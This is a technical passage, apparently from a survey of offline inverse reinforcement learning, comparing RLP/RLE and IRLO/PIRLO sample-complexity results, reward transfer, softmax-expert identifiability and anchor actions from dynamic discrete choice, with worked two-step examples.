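For a learner who can act in the environment, and so choose where to collect data, Zhao and colleagues propose Reward Learning with Exploration (RLE). RLE first explores without any reward, using a method by Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), to find a behaviour policy that covers everything reachable reasonably well. It then records episodes with that policy, while the expert gives the same kinds of feedback as before, and runs RLP on a subset of the data.

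In the two-step example, playing $a$ and $b$ equally often is such a policy, and it gives a coefficient of exactly 1 for every policy that doesn't randomise. In general, the exploration stage achieves a coefficient of about $A$, the number of actions, for every policy at once. Replacing $C^\star$ with $A$ makes the main term of the bound $H^4SA\log\mathcal N/\epsilon^2$, and the estimate is accurate along every policy instead of just one. The corresponding lower bound is $H^3SA\min\{S,A\}/\epsilon^2$, so the two differ by one factor of $H$ when there are at least as many actions as states.

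The stated number of episodes is valid only when the target error is at most $H^{-9}(SA)^{-6}$, because exploration then takes few episodes compared with recording. For 10 steps, 80 states and 4 actions, this threshold is about $10^{-24}$. The theorem therefore describes how the number of episodes grows as the target error approaches zero, and at any practical error the exploration stage could take most of the episodes.

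Lindner and colleagues studied the same setting earlier, using their weaker distance between rewards. Zhao and colleagues obtain the same rate for that distance and argue that Lindner and colleagues' published bound is too small by a factor of $S$, because its proof doesn't cover all the value functions at once.

### Using the reward in a changed environment

Zhao and colleagues extend both algorithms to an observer who learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another. Their measures of similarity, weak transferability and transferability, are modelled on the concentrability coefficient. The numerator is now how often a policy visits each state-action pair in the new environment, while the denominator is still based on visits in the environment where the recordings were made. If the resulting coefficient is small, RLP and RLE give an accurate reward for the new environment, and the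 number of episodes they need grows polynomially with the coefficient and the size of the problem.

Take the swapped corridors again, where $a$ now leads to $R$ and $b$ to $L$, and keep the varied recordings from the original environment. In the new environment, the policy "$b$, then $a$" visits $(s_0,b)$ and $(L,a)$. The recordings visit these with probabilities 0.1 and 0.81, so the coefficient is

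$$\frac16\left(\frac1{0.1}+\frac1{0.81}\right)\approx1.9,$$

compared with 5 for the same policy in the original environment. Changing the corridors makes this policy easier to evaluate, because the recordings contain many visits to $L$ and few to $R$. The policy "$a$, then $a$", which the expert follows in the original environment, now passes through $R$, and its coefficient rises from 0.39 to about 3.5.

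In the new environment, "$b$, then $a$" earns 1.5 under the true reward B. Under the estimates of B in the earlier table, it earns about 1.28 with the varied data and about −0.52 with the expert's recordings. More data would close the gap to the true value for the first estimate but not for the second.

Entry-wise monotonicity still holds in the new environment because it compares the two rewards entry by entry and doesn't involve transitions. The planning guarantee therefore still applies if the estimate is accurate along a policy that is nearly optimal there. But the expert's policy may no longer be optimal, so covering it isn't enough. The observer needs data covering the policy that is best in the new environment, which can differ for each feasible reward. Recordings of the expert alone cover that policy only if it stays within the state-action pairs the expert visited in the old environment.

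Even with good coverage, the transfer results concern only the error in estimating a chosen feasible reward, not whether the observer chose the right one. From the varied recordings, RLP can accurately estimate both "prize in $L$" and the penalty for departing from the expert, but the two rewards still lead to different first actions after the swap.

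## Can an algorithm return reward sets that bracket the true one?

RLP estimates a reward that the observer has specified by choosing $(V,A)$. It doesn't test whether some other reward, perhaps written by hand or produced by a different method, fits the expert's behaviour. The observer could test this, as far as the data allow, by checking whether the reward is in the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets, but the definitions of these sets use the true transition probabilities, which the observer can only estimate.

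Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms for computing the sets from recordings. IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data) puts the estimates directly into the definitions. PIRLO (Pessimistic IRLO) widens the gap between the two sets to allow for errors in the estimates.

### From recordings to a membership test

IRLO first uses the expert's recordings to list the states the expert reached at each step and the action the expert took in each. The expert never randomises, so one visit to a state is enough to learn the action. IRLO then uses the behaviour policy's recordings to list the state-action pairs that appear at each step, and estimates the transition probabilities as the fraction of visits that led to each next state.

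The algorithm then treats the lists and estimates as exact. Its estimated sub-feasible set contains the rewards that fit in every environment that agrees with the estimates on the listed pairs, and its estimated super-feasible set contains the rewards that fit in at least one such environment.

Each set contains infinitely many rewards, so nobody can write it out in full. In practice, the observer gets a test that checks whether a candidate reward belongs to each set. The test uses extended value iteration, which Auer, Jaksch and Ortner described in 2008. Ordinary value iteration works backwards from the last step to calculate the value of each state in one environment. The extended version calculates the highest and lowest values over a collection of environments.

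At each step, the test calculates an upper Q-value $Q^+$ and a lower Q-value $Q^-$ for every action. For a listed pair, both use the estimated transition probabilities. For an unlisted pair, $Q^+$ assumes that the action leads to the most valuable next state and $Q^-$ assumes the least valuable. The value of a state is the Q-value of the expert's action if the expert reached that state, and otherwise the highest Q-value of any action.

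A reward belongs to the estimated sub-feasible set if, in every state the expert reached, the expert's action is worth at least the $Q^+$ of every other action. It belongs to the estimated super-feasible set if, in those same states, the expert's action is worth at least the $Q^-$ of every other action.

The running time is of order $HS^2A$, because the test averages over $S$ next states for each combination of step, state and action. For 10 steps, 80 states and 4 actions, that is about 256,000 small calculations. In the original two-step example, IRLO needs only one run of the expert to reproduce the earlier results for the four rewards: A is in both sets, C is in neither, and B and D are only in the super-feasible set.

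### How many recordings IRLO needs

Their Theorem 5.1 measures error by the Hausdorff distance built on $d$, the distance that weights errors on covered pairs by how often the behaviour policy visits them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, both estimated sets are within $\epsilon$ of the true sub-feasible and super-feasible sets if the number of recorded runs of the behaviour policy, $K^b$, is of order

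$$\frac{H^3 Z\ln\frac1\delta}{\epsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac1\delta+S_{\max}\right)+\frac{\ln\frac1\delta}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho_{\min}}},$$

up to logarithms. Here $Z$ is the number of combinations of state, action and step in the behaviour policy's support, $S_{\max}$ is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step, and $\rho_{\min}$ is its smallest positive visitation probability.

The second term is the number of runs it takes to see every pair in the support at least once. A pair that the behaviour policy visits with probability $\rho$ is missing from all $K^b$ runs with probability $(1-\rho)^{K^b}$. The term comes from summing this probability over all the pairs and requiring the total to be small. When $\rho_{\min}$ is small, the term is roughly $\ln(1/\delta)/\rho_{\min}$.

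The number of expert runs has a bound of the same form, with the expert's smallest visitation probability in place of the behaviour policy's, and no other term. The accuracy $\epsilon$ doesn't appear because the expert's data are needed only to identify which states the expert reaches and which action the expert takes there. One recorded visit to a state gives the action exactly. If the rarest state on the expert's path appears once in 100 runs and there are 20 combinations of state and step to find, about 900 runs find them all with 99% confidence.

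The first term comes from error in the estimated transition probabilities. The entries of any reward in the true sub-feasible set can be adjusted so that the new reward gives the same Q-values in the estimated environment as the original gives in the true one. The adjusted reward passes the same comparisons, so it belongs to the estimated set. Entries for uncovered pairs don't need adjusting. For a covered pair, the adjustment is at most the largest reward times $H$ times the total error in the next-state probabilities.

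That error is roughly $\sqrt{(\ln\frac1\delta+S_{\max})/n}$ after $n$ visits, and $n$ is about $K^b\rho^b_h(s,a)$. Writing $\beta$ for $\ln\frac1\delta+S_{\max}$ and weighting each pair's error by how often the behaviour policy visits it, we get

$$H\sum_h\sum_{s,a}\rho^b_h\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{K^b\rho^b_h}}=H\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{K^b}}\sum_h\sum_{s,a}\sqrt{\rho^b_h}\ \le\ H\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{K^b}}\sqrt{HZ}.$$

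Setting this equal to $\epsilon$ and solving for $K^b$ gives the main term. The extra factor of $\ln\frac1\delta$ accounts for pairs that appear in the dataset less often than expected.

Unlike the bounds for RLP, this one contains no concentrability coefficient, because $d$ measures errors where the data are. RLP's error is measured where an evaluation policy goes, which may be somewhere the data rarely cover. However, $d$ gives a weaker planning guarantee. With the stricter distance $d_\infty$, the main term grows to order $H^4/(\rho_{\min}\epsilon^2)$, times the same logarithms and $S_{\max}$.

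If the only data are the expert's, $Z$ is the number of state-step combinations the expert reaches, so the bound does not depend on the number of actions. Estimation becomes easier because there are fewer transition probabilities to learn, but the target is less precise because the true sub-feasible and super-feasible sets are further apart.

### Close to the right sets, but on the wrong side

Suppose that $b$ in the two-step example leads from $s_0$ to $R$ with probability $q = 0.45$ and to $L$ otherwise. Reward B fits when $q$ is at least one half, and reward D fits when $q$ is at most one half, so D fits and B doesn't. If the behaviour policy tries $b$ 100 times, more than half of the tries reach $R$ in about 13% of datasets. In those datasets, IRLO accepts B and rejects D.

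IRLO's inner and outer bounds are both wrong here. The behaviour policy has tried both actions in $s_0$, so every transition has an estimate and the two bounds are the same set. A single set can bracket the true one only by equalling it, which requires exactly 45 of the 100 tries to reach $R$. This happens about 8% of the time. With 10,000 tries, the estimate is far more accurate, but the chance of an exact match is below 1%.

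None of this contradicts Theorem 5.1, which only guarantees that each reward in one set has a close neighbour in the other. If 51 tries reach $R$, IRLO rejects D but accepts a version of D in which the penalty for $b$ is 0.56 instead of 0.5. The difference may not matter to someone who needs a reward for planning, but someone who wants to know whether D could explain the expert's behaviour gets the wrong answer, with no sign that D was only narrowly rejected.

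Lazzati and colleagues therefore ask for a further property, inclusion monotonicity. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated sets should satisfy

$$\widehat{\mathcal R}^{\cap}\ \subseteq\ \mathcal R_{p,\pi^E}\ \subseteq\ \widehat{\mathcal R}^{\cup},$$

where the set in the middle is the true feasible set. On its own the property is trivial, because the empty set and the set of all rewards satisfy it. It is useful only together with an accuracy guarantee like the one in Theorem 5.1.

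### Allowing for every plausible environment

PIRLO makes the same lists and estimates as IRLO but doesn't trust the estimated probabilities. It considers every environment $p'$ whose next-state probabilities are close enough to the estimates on each listed pair:

$$\sum_{s'}\big|p'_h(s'|s,a)-\hat p_h(s'|s,a)\big|\ \le\ w_h(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2\beta(n)}{n}},$$

$$\beta(n)=\ln\frac{4Z}{\delta}+(S_{\max}-1)\ln\!\left(e+\frac{e\,n}{S_{\max}-1}\right),$$

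where $n$ is the number of recorded visits to the pair at that step, and PIRLO counts $Z$ and $S_{\max}$ from the recordings. Unlisted pairs may still lead anywhere. These environments form the confidence set, which contains the true environment with high probability.

The estimated sub-feasible set then consists of the rewards in the sub-feasible set of every environment in the confidence set. The estimated super-feasible set consists of the rewards in the super-feasible set of at least one of those environments. If the true environment is in the confidence set and the list of expert actions is right, every reward in the first set is feasible, and the second set includes every feasible reward.

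The table shows the effect for the unreliable $b$ at 95% confidence. The numbers of tries that reached $R$ are made up but plausible for $q=0.45$. A reward is "certified" if it is in PIRLO's sub-feasible set, "excluded" if it is outside the super-feasible set, and "undecided" otherwise.

| Tries of $b$ | Reached $R$ | IRLO accepts | PIRLO's range for $q$ | B (doesn't fit) | D (fits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
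| 100 | 51 | B | 0.27 to 0.75 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 460 | D | 0.38 to 0.54 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 10,000 | 4,520 | D | 0.42 to 0.48 | Excluded | Certified |

PIRLO needs about 3,000 tries to settle these two rewards because $q$ is close to one half. In the original example, where $b$ always leads to $R$, 21 tries are enough to certify B and exclude D. Rewards A and C don't depend on $q$, so PIRLO certifies A and excludes C even if nobody has tried $b$.

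The confidence set also requires that the expert's actions lead only to states the expert has visited in the recordings. The table therefore needs no range for $a$, which always leads to $L$. The two datasets can contradict each other, for example if the behaviour policy plays the expert's action and reaches a state missing from the expert's recordings. PIRLO then allows that state as well.

This rule makes the guarantee depend on seeing every state that the expert reaches. Suppose that $a$ leads from $s_0$ to a third state, $T$, once in 100 runs, and that the expert also plays $a$ in $T$. Fifty runs miss $T$ about 60% of the time. A reward of 1 for $a$ in $L$, 1 for $b$ in $T$ and 0 otherwise doesn't fit, because the expert would do better with $b$ in $T$. But PIRLO certifies this reward if $T$ is missing from the recordings, because it only checks the expert's choices in states on its list.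 The loss is small in this case, and the bound on the number of expert runs exists to rule out such omissions. But the bound depends on how rare the rarest state is, which the observer usually doesn't know.

### A relaxation that makes the test fast

IRLO's test needs only one extreme environment for each set, because the estimated value of the expert's path is the same in all the environments it considers. In PIRLO's confidence set, that value varies too, so checking a reward exactly would require finding the environment in which the expert's action does worst compared with each alternative. The unknown transition probabilities multiply next-state values that are also unknown, which makes the search a bilinear program, and these are hard to solve in general.

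Lazzati and colleagues avoid this by letting the two sides of each comparison use different environments. The sub-feasible set requires the lowest value of the expert's action over the confidence set to be at least the highest value of each alternative, while the super-feasible set requires the highest value of the expert's action to be at least the lowest value of each alternative.

The first requirement is stricter than the exact one, so the relaxed sub-feasible set lies inside the exact version. The second is looser, so the relaxed super-feasible set contains the exact version. Inclusion monotonicity therefore still holds.

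The relaxation can leave a reward undecided when the exact test would certify it. For example, in a longer process, $a$ and $b$ might both lead with certainty to the same state, $X$, while the expert plays $a$, which has an immediate reward 0.1 higher. The expert's choice is then right whatever the value of $X$. But if the data only show that this value is between 0.4 and 0.6, the relaxed test compares $0.1+0.4$ for $a$ with 0.6 for $b$ and fails to certify the reward. It succeeds once the range for $X$ is no wider than 0.1.

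Extended value iteration can carry out the relaxed test. For a listed pair, moving probability $w/2$ from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one gives the highest expected value within the allowed distance, and the opposite move gives the lowest. This requires sorting the next states by value, which raises the running time to order $HS^2A\log S$, slightly more than IRLO's.

### What the safe bracket costs

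By Theorem 6.1, PIRLO is inclusion monotonic and achieves the same accuracy as IRLO if $K^b$ also covers an additional term of order

$$\frac{H^6\ln\frac1\delta}{\rho^{E}_{\min}\,\epsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac1\delta+S_{\max}\right).$$

Here $\rho^{E}_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits any pair on the expert's path. The bound on the expert's runs doesn't change.

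The extra term comes from departures that rejoin the expert's path. The relaxed test uses the path's lowest plausible value when the expert follows it, and its highest plausible value when another action leads back to it. For a feasible reward to pass, we have to lower the rewards for departures by the gap between these two values. Each step along the path widens the gap by at most about $Hw$, so over $H$ steps it can reach about $H^2w$. We may need this correction at every step of the process, for a total of order $H^3w$. Since $w$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K^b\rho^E_{\min}}$, bringing the total below $\epsilon$ takes a number of runs proportional to $H^6/(\rho^E_{\min}\epsilon^2)$.

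The smallest probability appears, instead of an average, because an untried action might lead straight to the expert state with the least reliable estimates.

The additional term is modest in the two-step example with the varied behaviour policy, which plays $a$ 90% of the time in $s_0$ and $L$. IRLO's main term has $H^3Z=8\times6=48$, and the additional term has $H^6/\rho^E_{\min}=64/0.81$, about 79. The rarely tried $b$ doesn't affect the additional term, because only the expert's own pairs count towards it.

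If the only data are the expert's, PIRLO's additional term is at least $H^2$ times IRLO's main term, so the extra data requirement is large for long processes. Suppose a process has 10 steps, the expert reaches all 80 states equally often at every step, and the target error is 1, which here means an average error per step of a tenth of the largest reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, IRLO's main term is 64 million runs and PIRLO's additional term is 6.4 billion.

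Lazzati and colleagues describe a way to depend less on rare pairs. If the behaviour policy visits a pair with probability below some threshold, the observer can treat that pair as if nobody had tried it. The resulting sets are further apart, but estimating them takes less data. The threshold can't exceed the behaviour policy's visitation probability for any pair on the expert's path, so this helps with rarely tried alternatives but not with states that the expert seldom reaches.

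### Reading the verdict on a reward

A certified reward makes the expert's policy exactly optimal, however loose the estimated sets are. This holds whenever the true environment is in the confidence set and the list of expert states is complete, whether or not the accuracy guarantee holds. The same probability $1-\delta$ covers all rewards at once, so the observer can test as many as they like, including ones chosen after seeing earlier results.

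This makes PIRLO useful for checking the output of other inverse reinforcement learning algorithms. Lazzati and colleagues suggest this use and try it on highway-driving data. PIRLO can also narrow the set of candidate rewards before another method picks one. The certified set is never empty, because it includes the reward that penalizes departing from the expert.

A certificate may therefore be of little use, since PIRLO certifies this uninformative reward for any expert in any environment. With only the expert's recordings, the "bitter lesson" about declined actions also applies to every reward that PIRLO certifies.

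An undecided reward may become decided with more recordings, as B and D can when $b$ is unreliable, or it may stay undecided however much data there is, as they do if nobody ever tries $b$. PIRLO returns "undecided" in both cases. The observer can roughly tell the cases apart by setting all the widths $w$ to zero, which turns the test back into IRLO's. If the reward is still undecided, more data from the same behaviour policy probably won't help. The comparison that fails shows which action someone would have to try.

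A reward is either feasible or infeasible, however close it comes to fitting. With enough data, PIRLO excludes a reward that misses by 0.001 just as it excludes one that misses by 100. *Reward Compatibility* instead gives each reward a score, which is better suited to an expert who might make small mistakes.

### Lowering rewards or narrowing sets

RLP and PIRLO apply pessimism differently. RLP subtracts a penalty from each entry of a reward so that no entry is too high. PIRLO leaves the candidate reward unchanged, but uses a stricter test for including it in the inner set and a more lenient test for including it in the outer set.

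PIRLO can certify RLP's estimate of a reward while leaving the reward itself undecided. In the original two-step example, the 100 recordings from the varied behaviour policy include 10 tries of $b$, all leading to $R$. From these, PIRLO can only conclude with 95% confidence that $q$ is at least 0.31. Going to $b$ first could then be worth up to 1.19 under B, compared with 1 for the expert's path, so B is undecided. RLP's estimate of B from the same recordings gives $b$ a reward of 0.30 instead of 0.5 and lowers the rewards in $R$ to −0.40. Under this estimate, $b$ is worth at most 0.85 and the expert's path 0.96, so PIRLO certifies the estimate.

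The agreement isn't guaranteed. If the dataset contained only one visit to $(L,a)$ and nine to $(L,b)$, the simplified penalty from the previous section would lower $a$ in $L$ from 1 to −1 and $b$ from 0 to −0.22, so the expert's action $a$ would look worse than $b$. RLP guarantees that the expert is nearly optimal under its estimate only if the dataset contains enough recordings of the expert's path.

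Lazzati and colleagues object that Zhao and colleagues try to recover the original feasible set, which RLP can't do exactly from partial data, no matter how much there is. They conclude that rewards from this approach are safe to train on only if the behaviour policy covers everything reachable.

The first part of the objection is right, but the conclusion is too strong. Zhao and colleagues' distance $d^\pi$ counts error only where the evaluation policy goes, so it can shrink to zero even if the rest of the reward mapping is unknown. If the data cover the expert's path, their planning guarantee holds in the original environment even without full coverage.

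The objection does apply to everything outside the covered path. With only the expert's recordings, RLP's estimate of B stays far too low for $b$, while PIRLO's output leaves B undecided. RLP's lowered reward is more useful for training an agent where the expert acted, but knowing that the data don't settle B is more useful for working out what the expert values or for moving to an environment with swapped corridors.

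Lazzati and colleagues also criticise RLP's guarantee for needing a behaviour policy close to the expert's, since RLP penalises departures from the behaviour policy, whatever that policy is. But their own theorems assume that the behaviour policy takes the expert's action with positive probability in every state the expert visits, which is equivalent to a finite concentrability coefficient for the expert's policy.

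The two approaches differ more in how they treat rare states. Suppose the expert visits a state once in 10,000 runs and the only recordings are the expert's. The state's concentrability ratio is then 1, so its rarity doesn't increase RLP's bound. RLP can allow a large error there because the state contributes little to the expert's average return. PIRLO's bound grows by a factor of 10,000 because a certificate has to hold in that state too.

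However, PIRLO requires the expert's actions only in the states the expert reaches, while RLP requires them in every state in the behaviour policy's data.

### Is the cost unavoidable?

With the unreliable $b$, the boundary of the feasible set depends on the probability $q$, so estimating the set to within a small $\epsilon$ requires estimating $q$ with an error roughly proportional to $\epsilon$. That takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ tries, which matches how both theorems depend on $\epsilon$.

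In 2024, it was unclear whether the dependence on the horizon and on rare states could be improved. Lazzati and colleagues knew of no lower bound for estimating the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets from a fixed dataset, and they left the question to future work. Existing lower bounds apply to other problems. Komanduru and Honorio's 2021 bound, of order $S\ln S$, covers rewards that depend only on the state in processes with two actions. Metelli and colleagues' 2023 bound assumes a simulator. Zhao and colleagues' bound is for their own distance, and it can't be tight because it doesn't depend on $\delta$.

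Later work doesn't seem to have filled the gap. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) and *Reward Compatibility* both credit the 2023 simulator result with the first minimax lower bound for the feasible set. Such a bound gives the number of samples that even the best algorithm needs on its hardest problem. When the two papers describe the offline bracketing work, they mention only what it tries to learn. By contrast, for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues proved in 2021 that an algorithm can find a good policy with order $H^3SC^\star/\epsilon^2$ episodes, and that no algorithm can improve on that rate.

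Without a lower bound, we can't tell whether the factor of $H^6$ comes from the problem itself or from the way PIRLO solves it. Lazzati and colleagues prove a tighter bound for the super-feasible set when they drop the relaxation, which is some evidence that the method is partly responsible. But dropping the relaxation brings back the bilinear program, so the version that needs fewer recordings may take much longer to run.

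## Does it help if the expert sometimes picks other actions?

So far the expert has been optimal, and the observer's biggest problem has been the lack of data on actions that an optimal expert never takes. Real people sometimes take suboptimal actions, such as going down the wrong corridor, and recordings of them show where those actions lead.

The earlier definitions of fit can't handle such recordings. They treat every action the expert plays as optimal, so a single run with $b$ in $s_0$ would imply that $b$ is exactly as good as $a$. To learn from mistakes, the observer needs a model of how often the expert makes them. The most common choice is the softmax model, in which better actions are more likely but every action is possible:

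$$\pi_h(a|s)=\frac{\exp(Q_h(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q_h(s,a')/\lambda)}.$$

The noise scale is $\lambda$. The expert is $e\approx2.7$ times as likely to choose an action whose Q-value is $\lambda$ higher than another's. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the expert's policy approaches an optimal one.

Researchers justify this formula in two ways. In machine learning, the agent receives a bonus for randomising, in proportion to the entropy of its choices. In economics, each action's reward includes a random shock that the expert sees and the observer doesn't. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, explain that if the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, both accounts give the same choice frequencies and the same inferred rewards. In both, the value of a state is

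$$V_h(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp(Q_h(s,a)/\lambda),$$

which is slightly more than the best Q-value. Under reward B, for example, both actions in $R$ pay 0, but with $\lambda=0.25$ the state is worth $0.25\log2\approx0.17$. In the economists' account, this is because the expert can take whichever action has the better shock that day.

### From choice frequencies to rewards

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives $\lambda\log\pi_h(a|s)=Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s)$. The value $V_h(s)$ is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

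$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi_h(a|s)}{\pi_h(a'|s)}=Q_h(s,a)-Q_h(s,a').$$

An optimal expert's choice shows only that $a$ is at least as good as $a'$. A softmax expert's frequencies also show by how much.

Writing out the Q-value and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r_h(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi_h(a|s)+V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)V_{h+1}(s').$$

This is the earlier reward mapping, with $\lambda\log\pi_h(a|s)$ in place of the term for the loss from choosing $a$. When the expert was optimal, the observer could choose both the losses and the value function freely. Now the data determine the losses, and the observer can choose only the value function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that for any value function, exactly one reward produces both that value function and the observed behaviour.

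When the process has finitely many steps, the proof works backwards from the last one. There, any function $v(s)$ can replace $V_h(s)$. The reward is then $\lambda\log\pi_h(a|s)+v(s)$, and because the choice probabilities sum to one, the formula for the state's value gives $v(s)$. The same cancellation happens at each earlier step. Cao and colleagues also prove the result for discounted processes that run forever.

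In the two-step example, the reward has six entries, and the choice frequencies give one equation in each of the three states, so three numbers remain free. Suppose the true reward is B, with $\lambda=0.25$. The expert then plays $a$ 79% of the time in $s_0$, 98% of the time in $L$ and half the time in $R$. The zero reward no longer fits these frequencies, because it would make the expert choose evenly in every state. Reward D doesn't fit either, because it would make the expert usually play $b$ first.

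But an expert with reward B makes every choice exactly as often as one with reward E, which is B with 2 added to both rewards in $R$ and 2 subtracted from the reward for playing $b$ in $s_0$. Under E, $R$ is the best state in the process, but going to it is penalized by 1.5.

### Watching the expert in a second environment

If the corridors were swapped, the expert would play $b$ more than 99% of the time under B, to reach $L$, but would almost always play $a$ under E, to reach $R$. Watching an expert with the same reward in the swapped environment would therefore distinguish B from E.

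Let $d_1$ be the difference between the Q-values of $a$ and $b$ in $s_0$ in the original environment, and $d_2$ the same difference after the swap. The observer can calculate both from choice frequencies, and they satisfy

$$d_1=r_1(s_0,a)-r_1(s_0,b)+V(L)-V(R),$$
$$d_2=r_1(s_0,a)-r_1(s_0,b)+V(R)-V(L).$$

For B, $d_1$ is 0.33 and $d_2$ is −1.33. Their average is −0.5, so the immediate reward for $a$ is 0.5 lower than for $b$. Half the difference between them is 0.83, so $L$ is worth 0.83 more than $R$. Only a constant at each step remains unknown, and it doesn't affect any choice.

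Cao and colleagues give a general condition for this to work. The environments have transition models $p$ and $\tilde p$ and discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$, which may also differ. Adding a potential $w$ to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged in one environment, and adding a potential $\tilde w$ leaves it unchanged in the other. The observer can't detect a change in the reward that both potentials produce, which happens when

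$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'|s,a)\tilde w(s')$$

for every state and action. If this equation forces $w$ or $\tilde w$ to be constant, Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing. The two sets of choices then determine the reward up to a constant, or else no reward fits both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as observing two experts, who can be different people as long as they share a reward.

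An observer may learn nothing new from a second environment, even if it differs from the original. Suppose that $a$ leads to $L$ with probability 0.9 and $b$ with probability 0.4. If these probabilities fall to 0.6 and 0.1 in the second environment, the difference is still 0.5, so the expert chooses exactly as before. A small change in this difference adds little information. If it changes by only 0.01, the observer has to divide by 0.01 to find the value of $L$ relative to $R$, which makes any error in the estimated Q-value differences 100 times larger.

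When the reward is the same at every step, a deadline can replace the second environment. At the last step the expert considers only immediate rewards, while at earlier steps it also considers future rewards, so comparing its choices at different times separates immediate from future rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to a constant if the observer knows the value of each final state and the available actions are varied enough. In an environment without randomness, it is enough that some action keeps the process in the starting state, every other state can be reached from it within $d$ steps, and the process lasts at least $d+1$ steps. The two-step example doesn't meet these conditions because no state appears at both steps.

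### Every action appears eventually

A softmax expert takes every action with positive probability in every reachable state, so with enough recordings the observer can learn where each action leads, including those an optimal expert never takes. The observer can also establish that a declined action gives a higher immediate reward. Lazzati and colleagues showed that this is impossible with recordings of an optimal expert alone.

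This can take many recordings because, with two actions, the odds of choosing the worse one fall by a factor of 2.7 for each noise unit of difference between their Q-values.

| Gap in noise units | Worse action appears | Visits for 100 sightings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 3.7 visits | 370 |
| 3.9 | Once in 50 | 5,000 |
| 7 | Once in 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 10 | Once in 22,000 | 2.2 million |

An action that the expert picks once in every 50 visits has odds of 1 to 49, so the estimated gap is $\log49\approx3.9$ noise units. The standard error of this estimate is about 1 unit if the action was seen only once in 50 visits, and about 0.1 units if it was seen 100 times.

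If the gap is 10 units, an observer who watches 1,000 visits to the state has about a 96% chance of never seeing the worse action. If they never see it, they can say with 95% confidence that the gap is at least 5.8 units, but they can't distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 100. They also don't know where the action leads, so they can't calculate its reward.

States that the expert reaches only by mistake are rarer still. If reaching a state takes two mistakes of 10 units each, the expert gets there about once in 485 million runs.

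The concentrability coefficient from earlier measures the same problem. It grows as the expert becomes more reliable, because the recordings then show less about the alternatives. For the policy that plays $b$ and then $a$, it was infinite when all the recordings came from an optimal expert. With a softmax expert whose reward is B and $\lambda=0.25$, it is about 2.4. If $\lambda$ falls to 0.05, the expert plays $b$ first only once in 11,000 runs, and the coefficient rises to about 5,500.

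### Anchor actions

Economists studied this problem under the name dynamic discrete choice before machine learning researchers did. John Rust's 1987 model of a manager deciding when to replace bus engines started much of this work. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rawat and Rust explain that, in these models, people's choices look random because the analyst sees only part of what influences those choices.

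Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, showed that choice probabilities determine differences in value for any known distribution of shocks that has a density, including the Gumbel distribution. They applied this result to couples' contraception decisions, using data from a 1975 survey.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that an analyst must fix the discount factor, the distribution of shocks, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action before the data determine the payoffs of the other actions. Different assumptions about these lead to different payoffs that fit the data equally well.

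Machine learning researchers call the reference action an anchor. Let $\bar a$ be the anchor and $g_h(s)$ its assumed reward. Rearranging the reward formula for $\bar a$ gives

$$V_h(s)=g_h(s)-\lambda\log\pi_h(\bar a|s)+\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,\bar a)V_{h+1}(s').$$

The observer can work backwards from the last step to find the value of every state, and then the reward for every other action. In economics, the anchor is often the action of doing nothing, with a reward of zero.

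Each row of the next table gives a reward that is consistent with the behaviour of the expert whose true reward is B and whose noise scale is 0.25. The entries are in the order $(s_0,a)$, $(s_0,b)$, $(L,a)$, $(L,b)$, and then either action in $R$. The last three columns give the probability that the expert plays $a$ first. The bonus is an extra reward of 0.4 for playing $b$ in $s_0$.

| Reward | Entries | Original | With the bonus | Corridors swapped |
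|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (true) | [0, 0.5, 1, 0, 0] | 79% | 43% | 0.5% |
| E | [0, −1.5, 1, 0, 2] | 79% | 43% | Over 99.9% |
| Anchor $a$ at zero | [0, −0.5, 0, −1, 0] | 79% | 43% | 94% |
| Anchor $b$ at zero | [−0.5, 0, 1, 0, 0] | 79% | 43% | 0.5% |

After the swap, setting the reward for $a$ to zero everywhere gives the wrong prediction, because the true reward for $a$ is 1 in $L$ and 0 in $R$, while setting the reward for $b$ to zero gives the right one. The true reward for $b$ in $s_0$ is 0.5, but this error shifts both rewards in $s_0$ by the same constant, so it doesn't affect the comparison between $L$ and $R$. We can't tell from the original data which anchor is right, since both fit it perfectly.

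The bonus column is the same for every row because the bonus changes the reward by a known amount and doesn't change the transitions. The rewards differ only by potentials, which still cancel after the bonus is added. A tax that only changes what people pay works the same way. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues used preferences inferred from Danish car owners to predict the effects of tax rates that Denmark had never tried.

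Comparisons between policies in the original environment don't depend on the anchor either. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) prove this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* for any two policies and any reward that fits. They point out that one such reward is the logarithm of the choice probabilities multiplied by the noise scale. In the example, playing $a$ twice under this reward correctly yields 0.5 more than playing $b$ and then $a$, without any anchor.

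A prediction about a new environment or a new discount factor does depend on the anchor. Hotz and Miller suggested looking for a second agent whose observed behaviour matches what the first agent would do under the new conditions. Without such an agent, the analyst has to calculate the first agent's best response using the anchored reward.

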